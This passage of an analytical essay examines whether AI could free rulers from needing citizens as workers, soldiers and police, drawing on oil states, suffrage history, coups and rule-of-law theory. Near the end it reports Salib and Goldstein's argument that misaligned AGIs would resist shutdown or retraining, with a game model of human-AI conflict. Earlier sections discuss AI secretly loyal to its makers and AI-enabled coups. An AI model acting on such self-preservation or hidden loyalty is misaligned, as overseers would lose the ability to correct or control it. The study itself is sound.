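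AI income is also harder to collect than oil income. An oil field cannot be moved, and since the 1970s the governments of most oil exporters have owned their fields. AI companies are privately owned and can move their profits to countries with lower taxes. Competition from one another and from freely available models limits what they can charge. They also need immense amounts of capital, and a tax on profits raises little from a company that spends more than it earns.

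Much of the profit from AI may go to chip makers, electricity companies or landowners, and governments could tax them. But the history of oil suggests that who gets the money first matters. While foreign companies kept the profits, oil did little to entrench the rulers of producing countries. If profits from AI replaced wages and governments failed to tax them, governments would run short of money, and companies, rather than governments, would no longer need ordinary people.

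Even if governments did collect taxes from AI companies, they would depend on the companies that paid them. The theory of the rentier state holds that people who pay taxes can demand something in return, so a government that got most of its revenue from five AI companies would have reason to listen to them. Rulers of oil states avoided this problem once they had nationalized the oil fields. A state that lived on AI taxes might therefore be less free to do as it liked than Saudi Arabia, though the pressure on it would come from the companies rather than its citizens.

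Established democracies have a better record, and this is the most hopeful part of the comparison. India, Colombia and Norway did not become less democratic after finding oil, and apart from China, most of the countries now leading in AI are democracies. Drago and Laine accept the point about Norway but doubt that many countries can copy it. A deeper problem is that all of these democracies still needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so their record doesn't show whether democracy can survive without that need.

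Writers on AI sometimes make life in oil states sound worse than it is. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, state that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child deaths. A more accurate warning would be that people in oil states can be comfortable, but only for as long as their rulers choose to allow it or are afraid not to.

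Drago and Laine do not think fear of revolt will be enough. They argue that a government that buys off its people after a revolt can always return to repression, and that AI would help it spot threats early. Oman is evidence against the first claim, because its services have lasted half a century. The second claim is more troubling. If governments keep welfare because cutting it would rally the opposition, they may cut it once AI helps them stop an opposition from forming.

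Drago and Laine disagree with people who expect AI to make such pressures unimportant by producing so much that looking after everyone costs almost nothing. They reply that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit. A single well-meaning power could protect everyone, but nobody could stop it if it became corrupt. AI might also help people cooperate in new ways, though Drago and Laine expect it to replace workers sooner. They accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, and the dispute is largely over how long.

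### Keeping people needed, or giving them a share

Drago and Laine would start by keeping people useful. They want companies to build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them, and they want cheap AI to spread widely so that small firms and individuals can compete. In the longer run, each person might have AI agents that use that person's tastes and local knowledge to earn income for them. The state would tax the person rather than the agent, so it would still depend on its citizens for money.

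Spreading powerful AI widely could also let terrorists use it, and governments might respond to an attack by taking control of the technology. So Drago and Laine also propose large public programs to protect against engineered diseases, hacking and AI systems that escape control. Finally, they want to strengthen democracy while people still have leverage, through faster courts, limits on campaign money and AI tools that help the public track what governments do. They would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

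Proponents of making people more productive admit that it can only delay the point at which their labor is no longer needed. Even that is difficult, because an employer who can replace a worker for less money has little reason to buy a tool that makes the worker better. Some agents would earn an income for their owners, but if the agent does all the work, it is unclear why anyone would pay for the owner's tastes. If an agent earned money only because the law required it to have a human owner, it would be a form of property, and its owner would need the law's protection as much as any shareholder does.

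Governments could also tax the use of AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies already count to bill customers. Cloud companies would check the counts. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a company could not avoid it by moving its profits abroad, and countries without AI companies would get some of the money. The tax could keep a government solvent, but it would do little to make that government depend on its people's work.

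A public wealth fund is a more direct way of giving people a share. The state owns part of the companies on behalf of its citizens, and spends the returns on services or pays them out as a dividend. Drago and Laine propose such a fund, with a fixed percentage of its income going to citizens. Suppose AI companies' profits came to 40 percent of national income and the fund owned a quarter of the companies. Citizens would then receive 10 percent of national income without working. But Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. If so, a country whose fund took a large share of the profits would face the same problem.

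Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is popular and gives every resident a reason to care how the state manages the money. But in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut a year later. Legislators have argued about its size ever since. Alaskans could vote against the politicians who cut it. Kuwait has had a public investment fund since 1953, and it is now one of the largest in the world, but it gave Kuwaitis no power to stop the emir from closing their parliament.

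*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concluded that giving away a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving away a small part can trigger it. This counts against a token dividend meant mainly to keep people quiet. The paper also found that payments to individuals were better at preventing violence than payments to local governments.

Some economists have suggested that oil states should pay oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that the government has to ask for it. The experiment in Kananga gives this idea some support, since people there demanded more of the government as soon as it tried to tax them. But they could refuse to pay, whereas a government that sends out the payments can deduct the tax first. People would be in a stronger position if they owned shares outright than if they received a yearly payment,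 because the government would have to confiscate property to take the money back instead of passing a smaller budget.

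## What changes when rulers need fewer people to fight and police for them?

A government that wanted to confiscate its citizens' shares would need officials to take them and police to deal with anyone who resisted. Rulers have always relied on other people to use force for them, which gives those people leverage. They can demand something in return for serving in a war, and can refuse to fire on a crowd. People outside the army and police can threaten to revolt. These kinds of leverage need not disappear together. A government that replaced its infantry with drones would lose a reason to reward recruits but might still fear a revolt.

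### Votes in return for military service

Armies of millions are recent. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2014) measured the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and traced their growth to the railroad. Before railroads, an army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding countryside. Napoleon's troops moved quickly in part because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place.

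France first made major use of railways in a war in 1859. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were about two million men larger on average. The share of the population in uniform rose by about 2 percentage points, more than the eighteenth-century average of 1.6 percent. After 1970, when guided missiles let governments strike accurately from far away, the share fell by about as much. Onorato and colleagues are less certain about this decline because the great powers fought few wars after 1970.

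Governments had to recruit from every class to fill such armies. Until the late nineteenth century, rich men in much of Europe could avoid service or pay someone to take their place. Austria ended such privileges in 1868, Russia in 1874 and France only in 1905.

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, explain why an elite might give conscripts the vote. A government can force conscripts to turn up, but making them fight well is harder. It can promise them benefits after the war, but once peace comes it has a reason to break the promise. Soldiers who can vote are better able to make the government keep it.

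A simplified example shows when this would happen. Suppose an elite is at war and can win only if its soldiers expect benefits that cost the elite 10 a year. With a discount factor of 0.8, providing these benefits forever costs the equivalent of 50 today. After the war, there is a 10 percent chance each year of another one. If the elite has cheated its soldiers, they will not fight in it.

| Cost of a defeat | Expected yearly cost of cheating the soldiers | What the elite does |
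|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | Promises benefits and pays them, since cheating costs more than 10 |
| 80 | 8 | Grants the vote, since nobody would believe a promise |
| 30 | 3 | Concedes nothing, since losing is cheaper than paying 50 |

Democracy is therefore most likely when the threat from abroad is moderate. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, and later the German Empire, developed a welfare state without becoming democratic. They add that the theory applies only to mass armies of conscripts, since professional soldiers fight for pay.

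Many countries adopted universal suffrage during or soon after a world war, including Austria in 1918, Germany in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. Sweden and the Netherlands did too, although they were neutral in the First World War. They may have feared being drawn into the war, but other factors probably contributed too.

Britain's 1918 reform also fits only partly. It gave the vote to servicemen as young as 19, while other men had to be 21. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that women won the vote in return for their war work, but the British law excluded women under 30, who had done much of the work in munitions factories.

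Mass armies seem to have done more than the vote to bring about heavy taxes on the rich. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examined two centuries of inheritance taxes and found very strong evidence that mobilizing for war led to heavy taxes on large inheritances, but little evidence that extending the vote did. Supporters of these taxes argued that if the state could conscript labor, it should also conscript wealth. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, this argument became less persuasive as memories of the wars faded. The top rate of the US estate tax was 77 percent from 1941 to 1976 and is now 40 percent.

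The vote has lasted better. Britain stopped drafting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. So even if rulers granted the vote because they needed soldiers, keeping it did not depend on that need. But like the democracies that found oil, both countries still needed almost everyone's work and taxes.

Mass armies have also fought for governments that gave their soldiers no say. Russia had universal conscription for three decades before it had an elected parliament, and the Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history to fight Germany. Ticchi and Vindigni could reply that the German threat was so extreme that Soviet soldiers needed no other reason to fight. But a theory that can explain both democracy and dictatorship by the size of the threat is hard to refute unless someone measures the threat beforehand. Like the serfs'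 lords, Stalin's government used force to keep people it badly needed from leaving, placing units behind the front to stop soldiers from fleeing.

Rulers can also choose whom to recruit. The historian Harold James observed in Project Syndicate that Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and men from outlying regions to fight in Ukraine, and has largely spared the residents of Moscow and St. Petersburg. A government that can fill its army this way has little reason to make concessions to the rest of the population.

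### The fear of revolution

Sweden's conservatives accepted equal voting rights in late 1918, having seen what could happen to elites who resisted reform. Revolution had broken out in Germany a few weeks earlier, and the Bolsheviks had seized power in Russia the year before.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether rulers' fear of revolution helps explain the spread of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Because they couldn't measure that fear directly, they counted revolutionary events in other countries. An uprising in a neighboring country may encourage rebels at home, and it warns the government that it could face one too. Each additional event was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform.

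Revolutions abroad might have coincided with other causes of reform, so Aidt and Jensen accounted for income, education, war and changes that affected all of Europe at once. They calculated that any causes they missed would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the ones they measured to explain away the main result. This makes coincidence unlikely, though it does not prove that fear caused the reforms.

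*Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski 2009) found a similar pattern around the world when countries gave poorer men the vote. Women's suffrage had more to do with electoral competition, because parties supported it when they expected to gain from women's votes. Threats therefore explain only part of how democracy spread, since once some people could vote, politicians had reasons to include others who posed no danger to them.

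Rulers who fear a revolt can also suppress it. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite that faces a serious threat prefers to extend the vote if

R > (a − d)/(1−δ)

where R is the cost of repression, a is what the elite gets each year under its own rule, and d is what it would get under democracy. Suppose a is 10, d is 8 and δ is 0.8. Democracy would then cost the elite 2 a year forever, which is equivalent to 10 today. If repression costs 15, the elite extends the vote. If better weapons reduce the cost of repression to 5, it sends in the troops, although people are just as angry as before.

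Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, looked for this effect in the spread of 29 weapon technologies, from early rifles to combat helicopters, across all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. These weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, so a poor dictatorship today may have far deadlier weapons than European kings had when their countries were equally poor.

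The best-armed autocracies were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in a given year than the worst-armed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. This difference adds up over time. A country with a 2.3 percent chance each year would have about a 50 percent chance of becoming a democracy within thirty years, compared with about 26 percent for a country with a 1 percent chance each year.

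Dictators who expect trouble may buy more weapons, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those of other countries, giving more weight to nearby ones. In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) repeated the analysis, and the main results held when they left out any one country, decade or region. They were less sure that the predicted weapons were unrelated to wealth, trade and war, so part of the effect may have another cause.

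*A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) reports that the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democracy a year later by 15 percentage points in autocracies with less advanced weapons, but made little difference in those with more advanced weapons.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. Countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans were fairly well armed in 2011 but still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. This is a weak objection to Aidt and Jensen, because the number of privately owned guns is a poor measure of what rulers fear. An unarmed crowd can bring down a government if the army will not shoot.

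### When soldiers refuse

On March 11, 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the capital of Russia, and killed dozens. The next morning they refused to do it again. They went to nearby barracks to win over other regiments, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated three days later. The war had filled the city's barracks with new recruits, so the army he needed to fight Germany helped force him from power.

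In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides, and large nonviolent campaigns were the most likely to persuade them to do so. Soldiers may recognize relatives or neighbors in the crowd, and they are in less danger if they put down their guns when facing nonviolent protesters.

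Some of these soldiers probably changed sides because they saw that the government was about to fall, so the link overstates the effect of their refusal. A single refusal may also achieve nothing. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and in June the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

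Soldiers' refusal to follow orders works when it spreads faster than the ruler can replace them. Refusing is very risky for a soldier who does it alone but much less so if the whole regiment refuses, so each soldier's decision depends largely on what they expect the others to do.

### Guards who could take over

The people who protect a ruler can turn on him as well as refuse his orders. In 193 AD the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma: guards strong enough to protect a ruler from everyone else are also strong enough to overthrow him.

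Suppose a ruler's position is worth 100, and the guards would have a 30 percent chance of seizing it if they tried. If they had nothing to lose by failing, they would expect to gain 30 from a coup, so the ruler has to pay them at least that much to keep them loyal. If better weapons raise their chance of success to 60 percent, the ruler has to pay them at least 60. The ruler could save money by keeping the guards weak, but then a crowd might overwhelm them.

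Hariri and Wingender report from their earlier work that advanced weapons made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups. They suggest that modern weapons make it easier for officers to seize power but also make officers more content, and that these effects cancel out.

Rulers have tried to protect themselves by appointing relatives, hiring foreigners or setting up rival forces to watch one another. These precautions often make an army worse at fighting, and they can fail. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, one of the mercenary forces Putin had used in Ukraine, took over a Russian military headquarters and sent a column toward Moscow.

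This dilemma gives many people power that no constitution grants them. A dictator has to keep officers, police chiefs and their families reasonably satisfied. This power doesn't necessarily help anyone else, since a ruler can buy the army's loyalty with money taken from farmers.

### What machines would change

A loyal machine would protect a ruler without the dilemma, because it would not try to seize power, demand more pay or have relatives among the protesters. Weapons have long been reducing the number of people rulers need, and Wingender told Scientia that modern autocrats already need "fewer loyal men" than their predecessors did. But these weapons still needed people to operate them, such as helicopter pilots.

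AI has so far changed surveillance more than fighting. East Germany's secret police used about one percent of the population as informants in addition to its full-time staff, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post by an OpenAI employee. Cameras and software can do some of this work without anyone informing on a neighbor.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, uses government purchasing contracts and records of local unrest to study facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. In places that had bought more, good weather and other conditions that usually encourage protest then had less effect. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software afterwards, including products for private customers, so the government's fear of protest helped the industry grow.

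Comparing the effects of the weather helps because local officials cannot control it. But places that bought cameras may also have hired more police or addressed people's complaints, and either could have reduced protest. Even with the cameras, police still had to go out and arrest people. The cameras probably let the same number of officers control more people, which weakens the threat of revolt but leaves the officers able to refuse orders.

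Replacing the officers would be a larger change. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could reduce the number to a handful. They worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems secretly loyal to whoever made them, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. They want independent experts to check AI systems for hidden loyalties and several institutions to share access and oversight.

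Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, so the argument is about what could happen. It holds even if robots replace only some soldiers. In Petrograd, the tsar lost because after the first regiment refused orders, its replacements did too. A ruler with one force certain to obey might rarely need to use it, because human soldiers would be less willing to refuse orders if they expected the machines to win.

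The guardianship dilemma would remain, but rulers would have fewer people to fear, and each of them would be more dangerous. Somebody has to write a machine's instructions, update its software and hold the passwords. An engineer with that access might be able to stage a coup without the thousands of soldiers a general needs.

Von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons may become widely available within two decades, which could give governments a reason to fear their people again. This would be a dangerous way to preserve democracy, since terrorists and criminals would have the weapons too, and it might not work. Nonviolent movements have succeeded more often than violent ones, partly because they win over soldiers. If machines replaced those soldiers, people would be left with violence, which has usually failed.

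Von Knebel considers the automation of work and rising inequality the greatest threats to democracy, and the automation of armies a contributing threat. He stresses that there is little evidence, because modern democracy is young and major wars are rare. Drones are unlikely to replace soldiers entirely in the near future, but they could reduce the number a government needs, as precision weapons did.

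### From soldiers to suppliers

If soldiers lose their power to refuse, the companies that supply the machines may gain it. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one.

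The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This is the guardianship dilemma with a company in place of the guards. If a supplier can stop a government from using a model for surveillance, it might also be able to stop the model from working during a war. Courts disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

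A company that refuses a government's demands has some advantages over a soldier who does. It can withhold its product from an entire army at once, afford lawyers, and explain its reasons in public. But the government can turn to a competitor. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Windows on Theory, the agreement rules out using OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct lethal autonomous weapons. It also lets OpenAI build in safeguards and station engineers with the military.

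OpenAI's terms suggest that suppliers can obtain some limits while a government wants their best models. Suppliers would have less influence if the government could run a freely available model, train its own or take over the company. According to the post, the real test will be the safeguards and monitoring, since a contract only creates the conditions for them.

Even when suppliers restrain a government, ordinary people do not regain the leverage they had as soldiers. The Volynsky Regiment was full of men who shared the crowd's hardships, whereas a company's managers answer to its owners. They may care about surveillance now but later care more about winning the next contract. They might also use their position to demand favors for themselves.

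### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

Engineers could instead try to design the machines to refuse some orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. O'Keefe and his colleagues are especially concerned about agents that do government work, because a state could otherwise staff its offices and armed forces with "AI henchmen" that would commit any crime they were ordered to.

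Such an agent might be more reliable than a soldier. General Xu went to prison for refusing an order, and most people in his position would have obeyed. A machine wouldn't need courage to refuse, and if every copy refused the same order, the government couldn't simply find another commander. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would also preserve a useful rule of human armies, that soldiers should disobey clearly criminal orders.

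An AI that obeyed the law would restrain a ruler who had to break it, but it would help one whose orders were already legal or who could change the law. In Petrograd, the tsar's officers had the legal authority to order the troops to fire, and the soldiers who refused were committing mutiny. Machines that followed Russian law would have kept shooting. Many other rulers have changed the law before using force, by declaring an emergency or getting an obedient parliament to ban the opposition.

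Designers could program machines to follow basic rights as well as current law, or to refuse orders that would end free elections. Someone would then have to decide what those rights require, and people who disagreed would have reason to see the machine as an unelected judge. Human soldiers also disagree about such questions, but this protects people because a ruler cannot be sure how many soldiers will obey.

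An AI agent may also be unable to tell that an order is unlawful. Windows on Theory gives the example of a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit might look routine to the agent that carries it out. A human official who reads the news and talks to colleagues may notice that all the targets belong to the same party. Designers could give AI agents a shared record of their orders or let them report suspicions to a court, but the agency's leaders would have a strong reason to keep such a record from the agents.

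Combat makes it harder to design weapons that won't fire on civilians. A weapon may have only seconds to identify civilians, and an enemy who knew its rules could disguise soldiers as civilians to stop it from firing. Armed forces would therefore want a way to override the block on firing, and a ruler might be able to use it too. Requiring several officials from different institutions to approve an override would help, as long as the ruler had not appointed all of them.

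Anyone who can retrain a military AI can also train it to stop refusing immoral orders. A legislature could require outside inspectors to test the AI after every update and confirm that the approved version is the one in use. But the inspectors would need access to some of the country's most secret systems, which their own government would have to grant.

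## Does the law still bind the strong when they do not need the weak?

A government that lets inspectors into its most secret systems is obeying a law it could probably break, and so is a president who leaves office after losing an election. Judges command no armies, and the people who carry out their rulings often work for the government the judges ruled against.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people accept law because nobody is strong or clever enough to be safe without it. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Since nobody can count on winning, everyone has a reason to give up attacking others if the rest do the same. Hobbes thought they would need a ruler strong enough to enforce this agreement, but he placed that ruler above the law.

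In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked which rules any society must have if its members want to survive. He called these rules the "minimum content of natural law", and they include limits on violence and some respect for property and promises. Hart derived them from plain facts about people, including their approximate equality. Even the strongest person has to sleep, and nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, so people generally gain from restraining themselves if others do too.

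Hart knew that such facts could change. He imagined people with shells that made them immune to attack, who would have little use for a rule against killing. He also accepted that groups can be far less equal than individuals. A society has to protect enough of its members to hold together, but it can keep the rest in subjection, as slave societies did. Someone with an army of robots would have guards that never slept and would need no human helpers, which is close to the case Hart treated as imaginary.

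*Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman, 2002) found that a constitution can more easily be self-enforcing when no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. Suppose two groups dispute property worth 100, and a war would destroy 30 of it. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 35 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 35. Now suppose machines give one group a 95 percent chance of winning and cut the destruction to 2, so that it expects about 93 from fighting. The two groups could still avoid a war, but the stronger one has no material reason to accept a law that leaves it with less than that.

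### Citizens who agree on what counts as a breach

Few rulers could overpower their whole population, but many could overpower part of it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) therefore treats the defense of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would resist a breach together. Coordinating is hard because most breaches hurt only some citizens.

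In a simplified game, a ruler takes 4 units of money from the merchants, and then the merchants and the farmers each decide whether to resist, at a cost of 1 unit. The ruler falls and the merchants get their money back only if both groups resist.

| Who resists | Merchants | Farmers | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Merchants only | −5 | 0 | +4 |
| Farmers only | −4 | −1 | +4 |
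| Both | −1 | −1 | Loses power |

If this happened only once, the farmers would stay at home, but they might be next. If the ruler robs one group at random every year, the farmers lose an average of 2 a year. With a discount factor of 0.8, those future losses are equivalent to 8 today, so accepting a loss of 1 to stop them is worthwhile, as long as the merchants would do the same for the farmers. The ruler can prevent this cooperation by always robbing the merchants and giving the farmers 1 of the 4 taken, so that the farmers profit from the robbery.

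Even groups that want to help each other have to resist at the same time and over the same act. If the merchants think a new tax is illegal and the farmers disagree, the ruler faces only the merchants. A constitution can help by stating beforehand what counts as a breach. Weingast applied the argument to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II suppressed one party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then gave both parties the same list of things a king must not do.

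The ruler in this game falls because the two groups together control something he needs, such as taxes or soldiers. If machines replaced both, the groups could fail to remove him even if they agreed on what counted as a breach and resisted together.

Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, showed that people can sustain a legal order without police or a central government. Their model has one seller and two buyers. If only one buyer boycotts the seller for a season, the seller loses too little to be deterred from cheating, but a boycott by both deters cheating. Each buyer has their own view of what counts as cheating, so they need somebody to decide which acts deserve a boycott. A merchant guild could do this, or an official like medieval Iceland's Law Speaker, who recited the law at the yearly assembly.

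The buyers must be able to predict these decisions and trust each other to follow them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that the rules must therefore be public, clear, stable and general, and that whoever interprets them must be impartial and listen to the people affected. Legal philosophers usually defend these qualities on moral grounds, but in the model they are needed to keep a boycott together.

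Each buyer also has to think the rules are worth defending, even when the other buyer is the victim. This gives both of them some assurance of fair treatment. But a third buyer, whose purchases were too small for the seller to miss, would have no such assurance. Hadfield and Weingast state in a footnote that the rules have to protect only people whose help is essential to enforcing them. This point deserves more attention, because AI could put most of the population in the third buyer's position.

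In 1830s Georgia, white people could rely on the courts to protect their property, but the Cherokee could not. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling by keeping two missionaries in prison for months, and the federal government later removed the Cherokee. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* similarly describes the democracy that returned after the Civil War as self-enforcing "for white males".

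### Why rulers have accepted limits

In his 2003 essay *Lineages of the Rule of Law*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes draws on Machiavelli to argue that people with power accept limits on it because they need cooperation that force is bad at producing. People who expect arbitrary treatment hide their wealth, keep useful information to themselves and fight halfheartedly. A ruler who becomes predictable by following known rules gets more taxes and better soldiers. Holmes concludes that rulers give the most reliable legal protection to the groups whose cooperation they need most.

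Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, reached a related result about a leader's own followers. A leader fighting for power promises rewards to supporters but will be tempted to break the promise after winning. If nobody can hold the leader to account, few people will believe the promise. He can recruit more supporters by gathering them in a court that could bring him down if he cheated any one of them.

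*A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) offers a model of why an elite would agree to face the same punishments as everyone else. In the model, people contribute to society partly to avoid punishment and partly to keep others cooperating with them. An elite above the law contributes little. Once its members can be punished too, they contribute more, which makes their cooperation more valuable and gives everyone else a stronger reason to earn it. The elite accepts equal punishment if it gains more from ordinary people's extra effort than it loses in privileges.

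Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the model to explain the reforms in Japan after 1868, when leaders introduced some equality before the law to strengthen the country, without strong popular demand for it. They find that elites are more likely to accept equality when extra effort by ordinary people is worth more and when the state cannot punish people very harshly. AI could reverse both conditions by doing people's work and making them easier to watch and punish. Prosperity alone would not help, since in the model a general rise in productivity can even encourage elites to keep their privileges by letting them live well without extra effort from others.

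Myerson's argument would hold up better under automation, but it would apply to fewer people. A leader with robot soldiers would still need some engineers and allies, and might give them a court they could trust. That court would not have to hear complaints from anyone else.

Governments also use general rules because no official could judge millions of cases individually. The University of Oxford's lecture abstract *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) suggests that law is valuable largely because people have limited memory, show favoritism and struggle to coordinate, and that advanced AI may not share these weaknesses. With such AI, a government could set a separate tax for each household based on its circumstances. This might be fairer than a crude general rule, but a household with an unusually high bill could not easily tell whether the government had broken a rule, and its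 neighbors would have even less idea whether to help.

### When merchants left together

Foreign merchants in a medieval port had valuable goods, few local friends and no say in government. The ruler could promise them safety and then rob them. In a 1994 article, *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast explained why rulers often kept this promise and why merchants needed a guild to make them keep it.

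A ruler can profit from robbing a merchant even if some merchants stay away afterward. Suppose a port's yearly income from x merchants is 4x − 0.04x². Each new merchant adds less than the one before, and income peaks at 100 with 50 merchants. The fiftieth adds only 0.04. If the ruler robs one merchant of goods worth 5, and the victim and four friends never return, the port's yearly income falls from 100 to 99. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, that loss is equivalent to 4 today, less than the 5 the ruler took.

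If a guild makes all 50 merchants stay away after a single robbery, the port loses 100 a year, equivalent to 400 today. Even robbing all 50 would bring in only 250, so the ruler robs nobody.

Merchants are strongly tempted to break such an embargo. The first merchant to return to an empty port would be worth almost 4 a year to the port, about a hundred times as much as the fiftieth had been, so the ruler could offer very generous terms. The guild therefore has to be able to punish its own members. When the Hansa, an association of mostly German trading towns, imposed an embargo on Flanders in 1358, it threatened to permanently expel any town that broke it. Bruges tried to divide the towns by offering privileges to individual ones, but gave in two years later.

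Genoa was just as strict during its embargo of the Persian city of Tabriz in the 1340s. Tommaso Gentile, a merchant who had fallen ill on his way to China, took the shortest route home, which passed through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before a board of officials, who excused Tommaso because he had been sick and had carried no merchandise.

The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie objects that merchant guilds mainly pursued monopolies and special privileges, and that merchants traded safely in many places without them. Her objections are good reasons to doubt that guilds arose to protect merchants, or that they were good for trade overall. But they do not weaken the reasoning that rulers had more to fear from a joint embargo than from a few angry merchants.

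The calculation changes if the ruler can do without some of the trade. Suppose local workshops learn to make some of the goods the merchants bring, and would earn the port 40 a year if the merchants stayed away. An embargo would then cost the ruler 60 a year, equivalent to 240 today, which is less than the 250 he can seize. The merchants are as united as ever, but they lose their protection before anyone can fully replace them, like the farmhand whose employer got a machine.

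When Bruges treated medieval merchants badly, they could sell their cloth and wax in another town. A union of all the world's workers could threaten to withdraw all their labor, but if AI could do their jobs everywhere, no other employer would want that labor. The Hansa, a league of merchant towns, could also threaten war, which didn't depend on the value of its trade. Its towns fought the king of Denmark in the 1360s and won.

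### Trading with AI instead of fighting it

The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, applies similar reasoning to AI systems. It proposes letting AGIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Salib and Goldstein expect developers will often fail to give AGIs the goals people want. The owner of such a system would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist.

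In one model of the conflict, humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

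But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for time on a company's computers. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the right to make contracts would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. They think a right not to be shut down would do much less on its own. Humans would give something up and get nothing back, so AIs would expect them to revoke the right. People who lived on payments from the owners of AI, and gave nothing in return, would have the same reason to worry that the payments would stop.

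The sum of 5,001 assumes that both sides value a trade far in the future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is wrong. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. The argument can be repaired if trades are frequent enough, and for someone who discounts next year's gains by a fifth, slightly more than one a day would be enough. Even then, peace would be only one of two stable outcomes, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

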